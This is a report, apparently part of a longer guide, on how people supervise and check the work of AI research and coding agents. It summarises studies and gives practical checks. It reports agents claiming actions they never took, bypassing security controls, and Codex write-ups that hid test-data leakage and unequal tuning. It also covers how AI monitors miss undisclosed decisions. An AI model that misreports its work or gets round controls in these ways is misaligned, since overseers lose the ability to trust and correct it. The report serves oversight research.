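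Watching the agent narrowed people's attention to whatever it selected. One participant said of the other products on a page, "I did not even see other ones". Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent made a choice, and eight often missed its actions while switching between its written plan and the browser. Someone supervising a literature search could similarly check the papers the assistant opened and never think about those it skipped.

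The most serious failures may be the hardest to see. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) analyzed 163,487 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI agents, many of them focused on coding. They found 6,623 reports of an agent handling a task in a way its user did not expect, and sorted them into 23 categories. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that an agent kept running without making progress. One user said an agent apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. In another 10.3%, the agent claimed to have taken actions it had not taken.

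Reddit posts cannot show how common each failure is, so the researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each participant read scenarios for five of the categories and rated how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Participants tended to rate failures as more serious when they thought them harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control among the most serious, and five of the 17 people who assessed it had experienced it.

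These ratings are opinions about scenarios, not records of what people noticed during a run. The survey also misses failures that nobody noticed, so it probably understates how common hidden failures are. People forget even visible failures. Thirteen of 16 participants had experienced an agent that was excessively flattering or apologetic, but nobody mentioned this when asked to recall a failure. A laboratory that simply asks its members how often their assistant goes wrong would therefore get a poor estimate.

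### Choosing a signal to watch

A user cannot read everything an assistant does, but may be able to choose one thing to check that would reveal an important mistake. In the fly analysis from Passi and Singh's fieldwork, the agent used a single fly to represent the group, and its final answer looked normal. A plot with one point for each fly would have shown a single point where the scientists expected many, so they could have noticed the problem without reading the agent's code or log.

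The clinic's researcher could watch the number of appointments in the same way. A small script could count the rows after each step and pause the run if the total fell below 4,000. The script should read the data directly instead of relying on the assistant's count, because agents sometimes misreport what they have done.

A running count can also reveal gradual damage. *The Law of Stop* describes cases in which no single step justifies stopping an agent but the accumulated drift does. An assistant that dropped 1% of the rows at each of 20 steps would remove about 18% of the data, although each step might look like routine cleaning.

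Such a signal catches only the kind of mistake the user had in mind when choosing it. The row count would reveal the dropped appointments, but it would stay at 4,000 if the assistant kept every row and recorded the blanks as patients who came.

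## Checking the finished work

A reviewer can check an assistant's output, such as the numbers in a results file, or the method that produced it. In the fruit-fly case described earlier, an agent used one fly to represent the whole group, and its answer was still within the permitted margin. Passi and Singh describe the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Suppose five flies walk at 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 millimeters per second while the light is on. Their average speed is 10. An agent that copies the third fly's speed instead of calculating the average also gets 10, so comparing the two results would not reveal the shortcut. Copying the first fly's speed would give 6. The shortcut also discards the differences between flies, which scientists need to judge whether a change in speed is larger than ordinary variation.

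The laboratory could at least compare the agent's output with an answer it already had, but a researcher with a new question can often judge only whether the result looks plausible. That is an even weaker test than the one the fly analysis passed.

Quick plots help, but they miss some errors too. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent labels each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (on the ground) or "swing" (in the air). The lead researcher first plots the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong. But the plot can look fine when every label is one video frame off. This can happen when an agent passes data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one, and the code still runs without errors. Someone could catch the shift by comparing a few labels with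 the video.

The trace should show how the agent worked. Few people have time to read all of it, as with the log behind the trivia question about presidents' birthplaces, so reviewers have to choose what to check. Passi and Singh add that even a full log often leaves out why an agent relaxed a constraint or relied on one source over another. They also warn against asking the agent to explain its work afterwards, because its explanation may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

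### Checks that could not have found the error

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people make that choice. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible failure, where the code failed the supplied checks and a comment identified the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent error, where the code passed the checks but broke a requirement.

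The researchers told participants at the start that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent before handing in the work.

Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 attempts (39%) at tasks with silent errors, excluding one attempt whose outcome was missing. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the error.

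In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants checked the work beyond the required test, but often their checks could not have exposed the error.

| What happened | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required test | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error without recognizing it | 5 |
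| Recognized the error but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the error | 28 |

One task was to calculate a customer's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. But entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance would be above zero.

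Asking the agent to "check" its code without naming a risk was another general check. At the clinic, this would mean asking the assistant whether the analysis is correct. A specific check, such as asking how many appointments it left out and why, could expose the dropped records.

Participants with more Python skill fixed more of the silent errors. Advanced programmers fixed 57%, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a laboratory's most frequent user of agents may not be its best reviewer.

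Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the error, so this does not show that five more minutes of checking would have helped those who missed it. How thorough participants felt was a better indicator of whether they had found the error than how confident they felt. The 16 participants who fixed one silent error and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on a five-point scale for the task where they fixed it.

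A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) in tasks that immediately followed a visible failure, but one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

Another reason for caution is that the share of silent errors participants fixed dropped to 9%, below the 39% for errors that came before a visible failure. If their extra care had simply worn off, the share should have returned to about 39%.

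Participants did two rounds of three tasks and saw their results after the first round. They fixed 28% of silent errors in the first round and 51% in the second. More of their checks in the second round addressed the task's requirements, though they did not check more often. The improvement may have come from the feedback or from practice.

The tasks were short and had no real consequences, so people might take more care with their own research. But errors were unusually common, as in some of the approval studies. Four of the six tasks contained one, which may have kept people alert.

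### A clearer trace can bring false confidence

If people choose poor checks, a better display of the agent's work might help them choose good ones. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to design such a display for Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype described earlier. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

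The first study looked at the existing display, using the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks from the section on plans. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium question gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

In the second study, participants used one of three summaries to judge whether an agent's finished answer was correct. The summary was either a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, or a checklist of requirements for the answer with a list of the agent's assumptions.

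| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different questions, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the questions were. The participants' explanations are more informative. Many who accepted a wrong answer said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that its steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But the steps can look sensible even when the agent carried one out badly, for example by visiting the right website but reading the wrong price.

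For the third study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions directly to the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages and average ratings in the paper.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
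| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not help people catch more wrong answers. The difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected when using the ordinary trace. People caught errors somewhat faster with the new display, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the answer was right.

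One possible cause is the green check mark beside each requirement that the agent had supposedly met. The researchers added these marks by hand, following the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a check mark. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 11 missed errors for each display.

Participants did value the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. A researcher could ask an assistant for a similar list, including the alternatives at each point. As with its questions, the assistant can list only the assumptions and alternatives it recognizes, so a short list doesn't mean the work is sound.

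### Checking citations

Citations can also be falsely reassuring. In the second study, several people who accepted wrong answers pointed to the evidence attached to them. Some had not opened every screenshot when a claim had several. One participant observed that an agent's citations let readers retrace the agent's steps but not check what other sources say. These participants were checking short answers, so the study does not show how often readers of deep research reports open the sources.

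Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment. One had discovered that an article cited by an AI did not exist. This "snapped me out of it," the user said, and prompted more careful checking. Anyone who looks for a nonexistent article can find that it is missing, but a real article that does not support the claim is harder to catch because the link works and the title may look relevant.

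To check a citation, the reader has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim, including any numbers and the population they describe. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues were wary of facts that the agent had taken from AI-generated search summaries or from the titles on a results page. If the agent never opened the source, its claim may go beyond what the source supports.

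A long report may have too many citations to check every one. The reader can start with those the conclusion depends on, then check a random sample of the rest. If 20% of the citations are faulty, a random sample of 10 has about an 89% chance of including at least one faulty citation. If 5% are faulty, the chance is only about 40%. Finding no faulty citations in a sample of 10 is therefore good evidence that the share of faulty citations is not as high as 20%, but weak evidence that there are none.

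### What a write-up leaves out

A report can overstate a finding even when every number in it is accurate. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected examples in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* by running OpenAI's Codex on five research tasks adapted from publicly documented problems. The table shows what Codex reported in four of the tasks.

| Task | What Codex reported | What the report left out |
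|---|---|---|
| Choose the best version of a classifier | Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.0% | Codex had trained the winner on extra data that included altered copies of records from the test used to compare versions |
| Compare two ways of training a model | One got 215 of 240 answers right, the other 205 | Codex had tried 167 settings for the winner and one for the loser |
| Speed up an experiment and test its connection to an outside service | The connection test passed | The test can pass on a stored response, without contacting the service |
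| Compare a new search method with saved results | Both used the same configuration and random seed | After a software failure, Codex had changed how it assigned random numbers to each problem |

In the first two cases, the omission made the finding look stronger than it was. In the last case, Codex corrected the random numbers in a separate run, and the new method did slightly better (28.6 instead of 30.6, where lower is better). An undisclosed choice can make a result look better or worse, and readers cannot judge its effect if they don't know about it.

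The researchers ran each task again with a review procedure that made Codex inspect its code, data sources and records before reporting. Codex then found and disclosed the problem in every case. In the classifier task, it kept the original version instead of the apparent winner. The comparison covers only one run with the procedure and one without it per task, on problems Sun and colleagues chose, so it is more a demonstration than a measure of how often the procedure works.

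Queen and colleagues found related problems in DiscoveryAgent, the research system from the section on plans. It often ran many statistical tests and emphasized those that passed strict thresholds, when it should have presented the analysis as exploratory. At the usual 5% threshold, 100 tests of effects that don't exist will produce five "significant" results on average. A reader who sees only those five can't judge them without knowing how many tests were run.

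Ding and colleagues found that developers release code far more often than traces or random seeds, so outsiders often lack the records needed to find such omissions. The code might let someone repeat the winning analysis, but without a trace they may never learn about the other 99 analyses.

### AI help with checking

If people cannot read the whole record, another AI model might search it for them. DiscoveryAgent's audit agents are meant to do this and can, for example, find the file that supports a claim. A read-only audit agent can search the record but has no tools for editing it. Another form can also run new analyses, which it saves in a separate folder.

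Queen and colleagues first tested whether AI auditors could find false claims on their own. They took 50 claims from each of three systems' work on classifying variable stars, and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims and scored the auditors with the F1 measure described earlier, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms.

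An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's full record, but only 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging every claim as false would have scored 0.67, because half of the claims were false. An auditor that sees only the finished report is therefore little use for finding this kind of error.

Auditors scored lower on the records of Kosmos and an ordinary coding agent, where the evidence was more scattered. In one case, the researchers removed a warning that the coding agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission. Omissions like this may be harder to find than altered numbers, because the report contains no false figure to check.

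A second experiment tested whether audit agents help people. The researchers deliberately misreported some results in a paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's protein projects. Eight reviewers then had up to an hour to find errors in the paper.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, full record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported | 21 | 33 |
| Inserted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |
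| Reported problems that matched an inserted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |

Queen and colleagues report that reviewers with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as those without (3.50 versus 0.25). They also report a ninefold difference (42.4% versus 4.8%). Both ratios depend on the single inserted error that the group without audit agents found. If that group had found one more, the first ratio would have fallen from 14 to seven.

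The difference is still large for such a small study, but it may not all be due to the audit agent. Reviewers with the agent also had the full record of the research, while the others had only the paper and code. A fairer test would give both groups the record.

Both experiments mainly tested whether a report matched the record. The clinic's report would pass that test, because the assistant did calculate those percentages from the rows it kept. Audit agents that could run code sometimes also helped check whether the analysis was sound, which is a different task. In the genetics study, DiscoveryAgent had found that "relay genes" were especially likely to be promising drug targets. With an audit agent's help, the researchers repeated the analysis, accounting for how thoroughly databases described each gene. The link weakened and held up only for small-molecule drugs.

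### How well monitors find undisclosed choices

An auditor checking a specific claim knows what to look for, but searching a long record for a decision that nobody has mentioned is harder. Sun and colleagues tested this with AgentMonBench, a benchmark of 300 software examples.

In 100 records taken from real coding sessions, the user later objected to something the agent had done. Eight models saw each record up to the objection and had to identify the decision that most needed the user's confirmation. Using the raw record, the models cited at least one relevant piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. The researchers' method, which groups the evidence by activity, raised that range to 37% to 61%.

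In another 100 examples, the researchers changed five documented behaviors in a program without causing its existing tests to fail. Even with the grouped evidence, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.73 out of 1 for explaining these changes. The remaining examples tested whether models could spot behavior that an incomplete set of requirements did not specify.

Sun and colleagues examined three of the models in detail. Whenever one of them failed on a real coding session, the text it had received already contained the relevant events, but the model did not recognize their importance, as happened with some of the people in *Looks Fine to Me*. More evidence would therefore not have fixed most of the failures.

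False alarms are a problem too. The researchers gave the same three models 50 sessions with a decision that the agent should have disclosed and 50 without one. These are the results with the grouped evidence:

| Model | Sessions correctly flagged | Sessions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

Luna flagged nearly everything, so its warnings contained little information. GLM-5.3 was more selective, but if 10 of 100 sessions contained such a decision, it would flag about five of those 10 and 14 of the other 90. The user would have to check 19 warnings to find five real problems, and would get no warning about the other five.

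### When the checking model is wrong too

A user can resolve a false alarm by checking the evidence. In the audit experiment, an agent reported a statistical inconsistency in the paper. Because the reviewer knew enough to object, they could point to a figure that seemed to contradict the claim. The agent then found that it had confused two different quantities and withdrew the claim.

A missed error is more dangerous, because a clean audit gives the user nothing to question and may make them check less carefully. Suppose 100 analyses each contain a silent error. The AI finds 60 of them and a careful reader finds 16 of the remaining 40, for a total of 76. If the clean audits reassure the reader, who then finds only 4, the total falls to 64. A laboratory that treats the AI and the reader as independent checks will then overestimate how many errors they catch.

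The second check also adds less if the assistant and the checker tend to make the same mistakes. Asking an agent to review its own work is especially risky, since it may repeat the assumption that caused the error. A model from a different family, like the one Vaccaro and colleagues used to check their automated literature review, may have different weaknesses, though it could still share some.

Ding and colleagues describe an early example from ChemCrow, a system that gave a language model chemistry tools. Its developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when evaluating its own work. Current models are far more capable, but AgentMonBench shows that they still miss important decisions.

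Ding and colleagues rank ways of verifying a claim by how much they can establish. Formal proofs come first, followed by tests that run code and by physical experiments. Human judgment and a model's opinion are near the bottom. So it is often better to ask a checking model for a test that would fail if the analysis were wrong than for its opinion. The user still has to confirm that the test addresses the right risk.

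### An order of checks for a data analysis

The checks below start with quick ones that, if failed, could make the rest pointless. The order is based on the failures described in this section, but none of the studies tested the sequence itself.

1. **Count the data.** Compare the number of records in the original file with the number in the analysis, separately for each group. The assistant should account for every missing record, such as the clinic's blank ones.
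2. **Follow a few records through.** Pick several at random and trace them from the original file to the final table. This can reveal labels attached to the wrong rows, like the shifted video frames in the fly data.
3. **Read the code that decides what counts.** These are usually the few lines that filter, combine, group or average the data. Compare them with normal practice in the field, such as averaging each fly's speed before averaging across the group.
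4. **Run a small test with a known answer.** For the clinic, enter four appointments: two attended, one marked as missed and one blank. The missed rate should be 50%. Code that drops the blank gives 33%.
5. **Look for an unfair comparison.** Ask how many analyses the assistant tried, whether it put equal effort into each option, and whether any data used to judge the result also helped produce it.
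6. **Rerun the analysis from the original data.** This confirms that the code produces the reported numbers, but not that the method is right.
7. **Ask a different model specific questions.** Give it the full record, and ask it to name the file and line that support each answer. Open those files, and don't treat "no problems found" as proof.
8. **Compare the write-up with the results.** Look for missing warnings and for claims about causes that the analysis cannot support. Then open the sources behind the main conclusions.

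The fourth check depends on knowledge that may not be in any file. Someone who doesn't know that a blank means a missed appointment would write the test with the wrong expected answer, and the faulty code would pass. A reviewer from outside the clinic should ask the front desk staff how they record attendance before starting.

After the assistant fixes an error, the reviewer should repeat the earlier checks on the new version, starting with the count.

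## The time, skill, information and authority that overseers need

To carry out the checks in the previous section, a reviewer needs the original files, several free hours, some idea of how assistants fail, and the power to hold back a report. Whether they have all this depends largely on the company that built the assistant and the organization that uses it.

### Four conditions for oversight

Passi and Singh name four conditions for supervising an agent effectively: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. The table applies them to the clinic.

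| Condition | What the overseer needs | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A realistic idea of what the agent can do and how it fails | The researcher knows that assistants often drop incomplete rows |
| Observation | A view of the intermediate steps that they can interpret | The researcher sees the row count fall from 4,000 to 3,700 |
| Control | Limits on the agent's tools, data and actions | The assistant must ask before it excludes any data |
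| Intervention | A way to pause, correct or undo the work in time | The researcher can order a new analysis before the managers see the report |

Intervention depends on the other three conditions, because a researcher who never sees the row count has no reason to stop the run. Yet in the products Passi and Singh have observed, builders focus on intervention, and sometimes control, and neglect knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation request is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent did. Another is that the market tends to reward agents that finish work smoothly, even if their work is hard to inspect.

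This is an informed judgment, since they did not count features across products. It fits the survey of approval designs described earlier, in which most requests showed only a raw command. But showing people more is not enough. The redesigned Magentic-UI trace listed the agent's assumptions but did not help people catch more wrong answers, as they also needed to know which assumptions to doubt.

Users need knowledge even when the agent has visibly fallen short. If it completes 80% of a task, the user has to work out whether the rest only needs routine tidying or whether the agent misunderstood the whole task.

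### Blame without the power to prevent harm

A person can be accountable for an agent's work without meeting these conditions. Passi and Singh call people in this position "moral crumple zones", a term from a 2019 paper by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the person nearest the failure may take the blame, which protects the technology and the organizations behind it.

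Suppose the company that makes the clinic's assistant has set it to drop incomplete rows without mentioning them in its summary. The clinic's IT department gives staff the summary but not the trace. A manager wants the report by the end of the day, and the researcher approves it. When someone later finds the error, the only human decision on record is the researcher's approval, although the company, the IT department and the manager all made the error harder to catch.

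When OpenAI announced an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and users could stop it at any time. By Passi and Singh's standard, these features let users control the agent and intervene, but don't show whether users could tell that something had gone wrong.

Their recommendations for organizations are mostly about authority. An organization should specify who can halt an agent, cancel its passwords, inspect its trace, demand a rerun and contest a result before anyone relies on it. It should make this work part of those people's jobs and give them time and training for it. Before adopting a product, it should also secure access to the logs it would need after a failure and agree on what counts as an incident, which for Passi and Singh would include flawed methods as well as security breaches.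 These proposals come from fieldwork and interviews, and nobody has tested whether organizations that follow them catch more errors.

### The argument that oversight wears people down

Meeting the four conditions once may not be enough if using agents gradually weakens the people who supervise them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make this argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summarizing it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh were among the critics of fully autonomous agents discussed earlier. Passi co-wrote the account of the four conditions, so that account and this paper are not independent.

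One argument, which updates Bainbridge's ironies of automation, is that delegating work to an agent leaves people less prepared to supervise it. Supervision is demanding because users have to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's actions, following its changing plan and anticipating side effects. Delegating gives them less practice at finding evidence, questioning claims and doing the task themselves, which are the abilities they need to judge the agent. The more reliable the agent becomes, the less often they have to use those abilities, so they are least prepared when a rare failure occurs.

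Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, a tired user's careless approvals enter the data used to improve the agent. Later versions may learn to produce confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve. They present this as a risk and do not measure whether it has happened.

Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person is expected to authorize. This difference may make agents harder to oversee, but it does not show that overseeing them erodes people's skill. The best evidence on skill loss comes from experiments that let people use AI and then test them without it.

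### What happens when the AI is taken away

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews many of these experiments, which have had mixed results. They include trials by Bastani and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, Contractor and Reyes, and Barcaui.

| Experiment | Participants | Type of AI help | Later result without AI, compared with people who had no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
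| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 high-school mathematics students | Unrestricted GPT-4 | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | Another group in the same trial | GPT-4 set to give hints instead of solutions | No detectable difference |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 software developers learning a new library | A coding assistant | Quiz scores 0.74 standard deviations lower |
| Barcaui | 120 learners | An unrestricted chatbot | Test scores 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
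| Contractor and Reyes | 211 learners | An AI assistant | Test scores 0.27 standard deviations higher, with most of the gain remaining after a week |

Bastani and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the tool's design matters, because they randomly assigned students to different versions of it. Students' practice scores rose by 48% with the unrestricted version and by 127% with the one that gave hints. These scores, achieved with AI help, did not show what students had learned. In Contractor and Reyes' trial, most of the benefit went to people who asked for explanations. People who had the assistant write text for them did not keep their gains after losing access to it. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated from the start.

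The losses can appear quickly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 354 people to solve fraction problems with or without AI, then had everyone solve the same problems unaided. People who had used AI solved 57% of the unaided problems, and the others solved 73%, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). The AI group also gave up on more of the problems. The study took about 13 minutes, and participants lost access to the AI without warning, so the result may reflect lost effort or momentum more than lost skill.

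*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compares 29 programming students who used AI with 26 who did not. Immediately after the session, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 48% of those with AI. In a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the other group. The students without AI worked for nearly twice as long on one task, which may explain part of the difference. Still, it is harder to notice a wrong step in an analysis if you cannot remember what the analysis contains.

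Relying on AI may slow experts' skill development less than other people's. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice that suggested reliance on AI was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to two elite competitions. The data are observational, and those competitions select people who have already acquired the skill.

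*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that prompted people to think about how they were using the AI. On a test without AI, those who received the feedback scored close to the no-AI group. The feedback may have prevented a loss of skill, but it did not make people better than the no-AI group.

These results support a narrower claim than Mitchell and colleagues' claim. People who let AI do a task for them often learn less about it, while people who use AI for hints or explanations may learn as much or more. Most participants were learning something new, so the experiments don't show that an experienced biologist who delegates analyses will forget how to judge them. The experiments also tested whether people could do a task, not whether they could supervise an agent doing it.

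*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) comes closer to answering that second question by surveying people three times about their confidence in solving problems and verifying AI answers. It interprets declines in confidence as skill erosion. But the study had no control group, and people can also become less confident because they have learned how often AI is wrong.

The risk is greatest for researchers who use an assistant to work outside their own field, where even senior researchers are learners. The clinic's researcher may never learn to choose a statistical test if the assistant always does it. A laboratory should also be careful about choosing reviewers based on how well they do with AI, because in the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people scored higher while using AI than they did afterwards without it.

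### Keeping the skill to judge the work

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI and sometimes record their own view before seeing the agent's. At the clinic, the researcher could decide how to treat blank records before reading the assistant's plan, and analyze a small sample by hand every few months. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly proposes giving people some tasks that an AI could do more efficiently, so they keep their skills. For junior staff, it suggests that agents start by sharing the work and gradually withdraw their help.

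These measures take time now, and nobody has measured their later benefit for research assistants. They may also be unpopular, since Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce overreliance.

Organizations also need a supply of future overseers. At Anthropic, the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that if the software industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones. The same could happen in a laboratory that gives agents the routine analyses students used to learn from.

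### How much time supervision takes

Few organizations have measured what overseers need. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own staff, provides some of the best figures, but none directly measures the hours people spend supervising agents.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 10% of sessions in fall 2025, 22% in spring 2026 | Share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to "meta-work", such as managing agents |
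| About 80% of session time | Time that agents spent waiting for a person |
| Six agent hours per employee hour in August 2026 | Work by agents that employees directed themselves |
| 12 to 424 hours per person per week, depending on the team | Time it would take to read everything the agents wrote |

The first figure is a share of chats, not of working time, so a five-minute session counted as much as a five-hour one. According to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), an automatic classifier used one-line summaries of 2,000 chats to label each chat as meta-work or not. Meta-work included writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning and reviewing the work of other agents, building monitoring tools, and documenting how to work.

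The figure could overstate supervision, because writing instructions is partly preparation, or understate it, because an hour spent checking a result in an ordinary session or outside the chat may add nothing to the total. It does show that managing agents became a larger part of what Anthropic's employees used Claude for. The infrastructure team had the highest share, at 29%.

Hochstein reports that marketing staff would need an estimated 12 hours to read a week's output, finance staff 43 hours, and engineers and researchers 424 hours, assuming they read 250 words a minute. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week reading would get through about 9% of the output.

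Anthropic's engineers evidently did not read everything, yet *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that they later removed or reverted agent-written code about as often as code they had written by hand. The comparison matched code by person, month and folder. This is some reassurance about visible faults, but people remove code only when they find something wrong with it, so the comparison provides little evidence about errors that go unnoticed. Anthropic also builds the agents it studied and did not release the underlying data.

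Anthropic reports separately that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but that figure does not distinguish supervising from other uses. Overseers also do some of their work before the agent runs. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, scientists debated how much of the method to explain to an agent. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with a detailed prompt than with a brief one, but it cost more to run because it processed more text.

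### One person, several agents

Each additional agent adds to the demands on the person overseeing it, who may be tempted to start more when agents spend most of a session waiting. One Anthropic employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Suppose each agent works for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of a person's attention. One person can keep five agents busy, because checking all five takes 15 minutes, the same time one agent takes to work and be checked. With ten agents, a round of checks takes 30 minutes, and each agent works for only 12 of them. To keep all ten busy, the person would have to cut each check from three minutes to 80 seconds. If it took a minute to remember what each agent was doing, only 20 seconds would remain to judge its work.

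The person could instead leave some agents idle. Hochstein notes that Anthropic's study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An hour of waiting usually does a laboratory far less harm than a false finding, so the number of agents should depend on how many results someone can check properly.

Agents also make minor requests seem as urgent as serious ones. An engineer in the study compared them to children, one asking for help opening a juice box as urgently as another asks for help with a bleeding finger. Some employees built an agent to sort the other agents' requests. This saves time, but if the sorting agent ranks a serious problem as minor, a person may never see it.

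People can miss more when they divide their attention, as in the flight simulation described earlier. Errors can also pass between agents. If one agent cleans the clinic's data and another writes the report, the second may have no record that the first dropped 300 rows. The workforce study describes these problems but does not measure how many errors people catch as the number of agents grows.

### What the law and research institutions require

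Some rules require organizations to support overseers. The most detailed are in the EU AI Act, but its duties on human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires the companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay alert to automation bias, override a result and stop the system. As written, the article covers all four conditions that Passi and Singh describe.

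Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It does not specify how much time those people need. Mitchell and colleagues criticize governance frameworks in general for including little about whether people can realistically do what the rules expect at each decision.

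Neither article applies to most AI research assistants. High-risk uses include hiring, grading students and safety components of certain regulated products, but not ordinary literature searches or data analysis. The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A general coding agent probably doesn't qualify for that exemption, because companies sell it for many purposes. Still, using it to analyze appointments does not make it high-risk. If the clinic built a tool to decide which emergency patients to treat first, that tool would be high-risk, even if the idea came from a research project.

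The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The current dates are in the Act as amended in 2026.

Journal and funder rules are more likely to affect an ordinary research assistant. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells authors to disclose their use of AI and not to list an AI as an author. Authors remain responsible for the whole paper, including anything the AI produced. In July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health said it would not treat grant applications as the applicants' original ideas if AI had substantially developed them.

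These rules assign responsibility, but they do not ensure that researchers have a readable trace or time to check it. Readers can learn from a disclosure that the authors used AI, but not whether anyone looked for dropped records. The laboratory itself has to set aside time for review and name someone who can delay a submission.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that this person not benefit from the work they approve. That is difficult in research because the scientist who knows the data best is often the one who most wants to publish. A colleague who is not an author could do the final review, and the scientist could explain the data to them. At the clinic, the colleague would also need to talk to the front desk, or they might approve the same mistake about the blank records.

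## Testing whether people catch errors

An organization can give its reviewers time, training and authority and still not know whether they catch errors. Many products can record how often people approve requests, but the approval rate alone doesn't show whether they reject the right ones. Suppose two people each review 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. If one rejects only the 10 dangerous requests and the other rejects only 10 safe ones, both have an approval rate of 99%, even though the second person approved every dangerous request.

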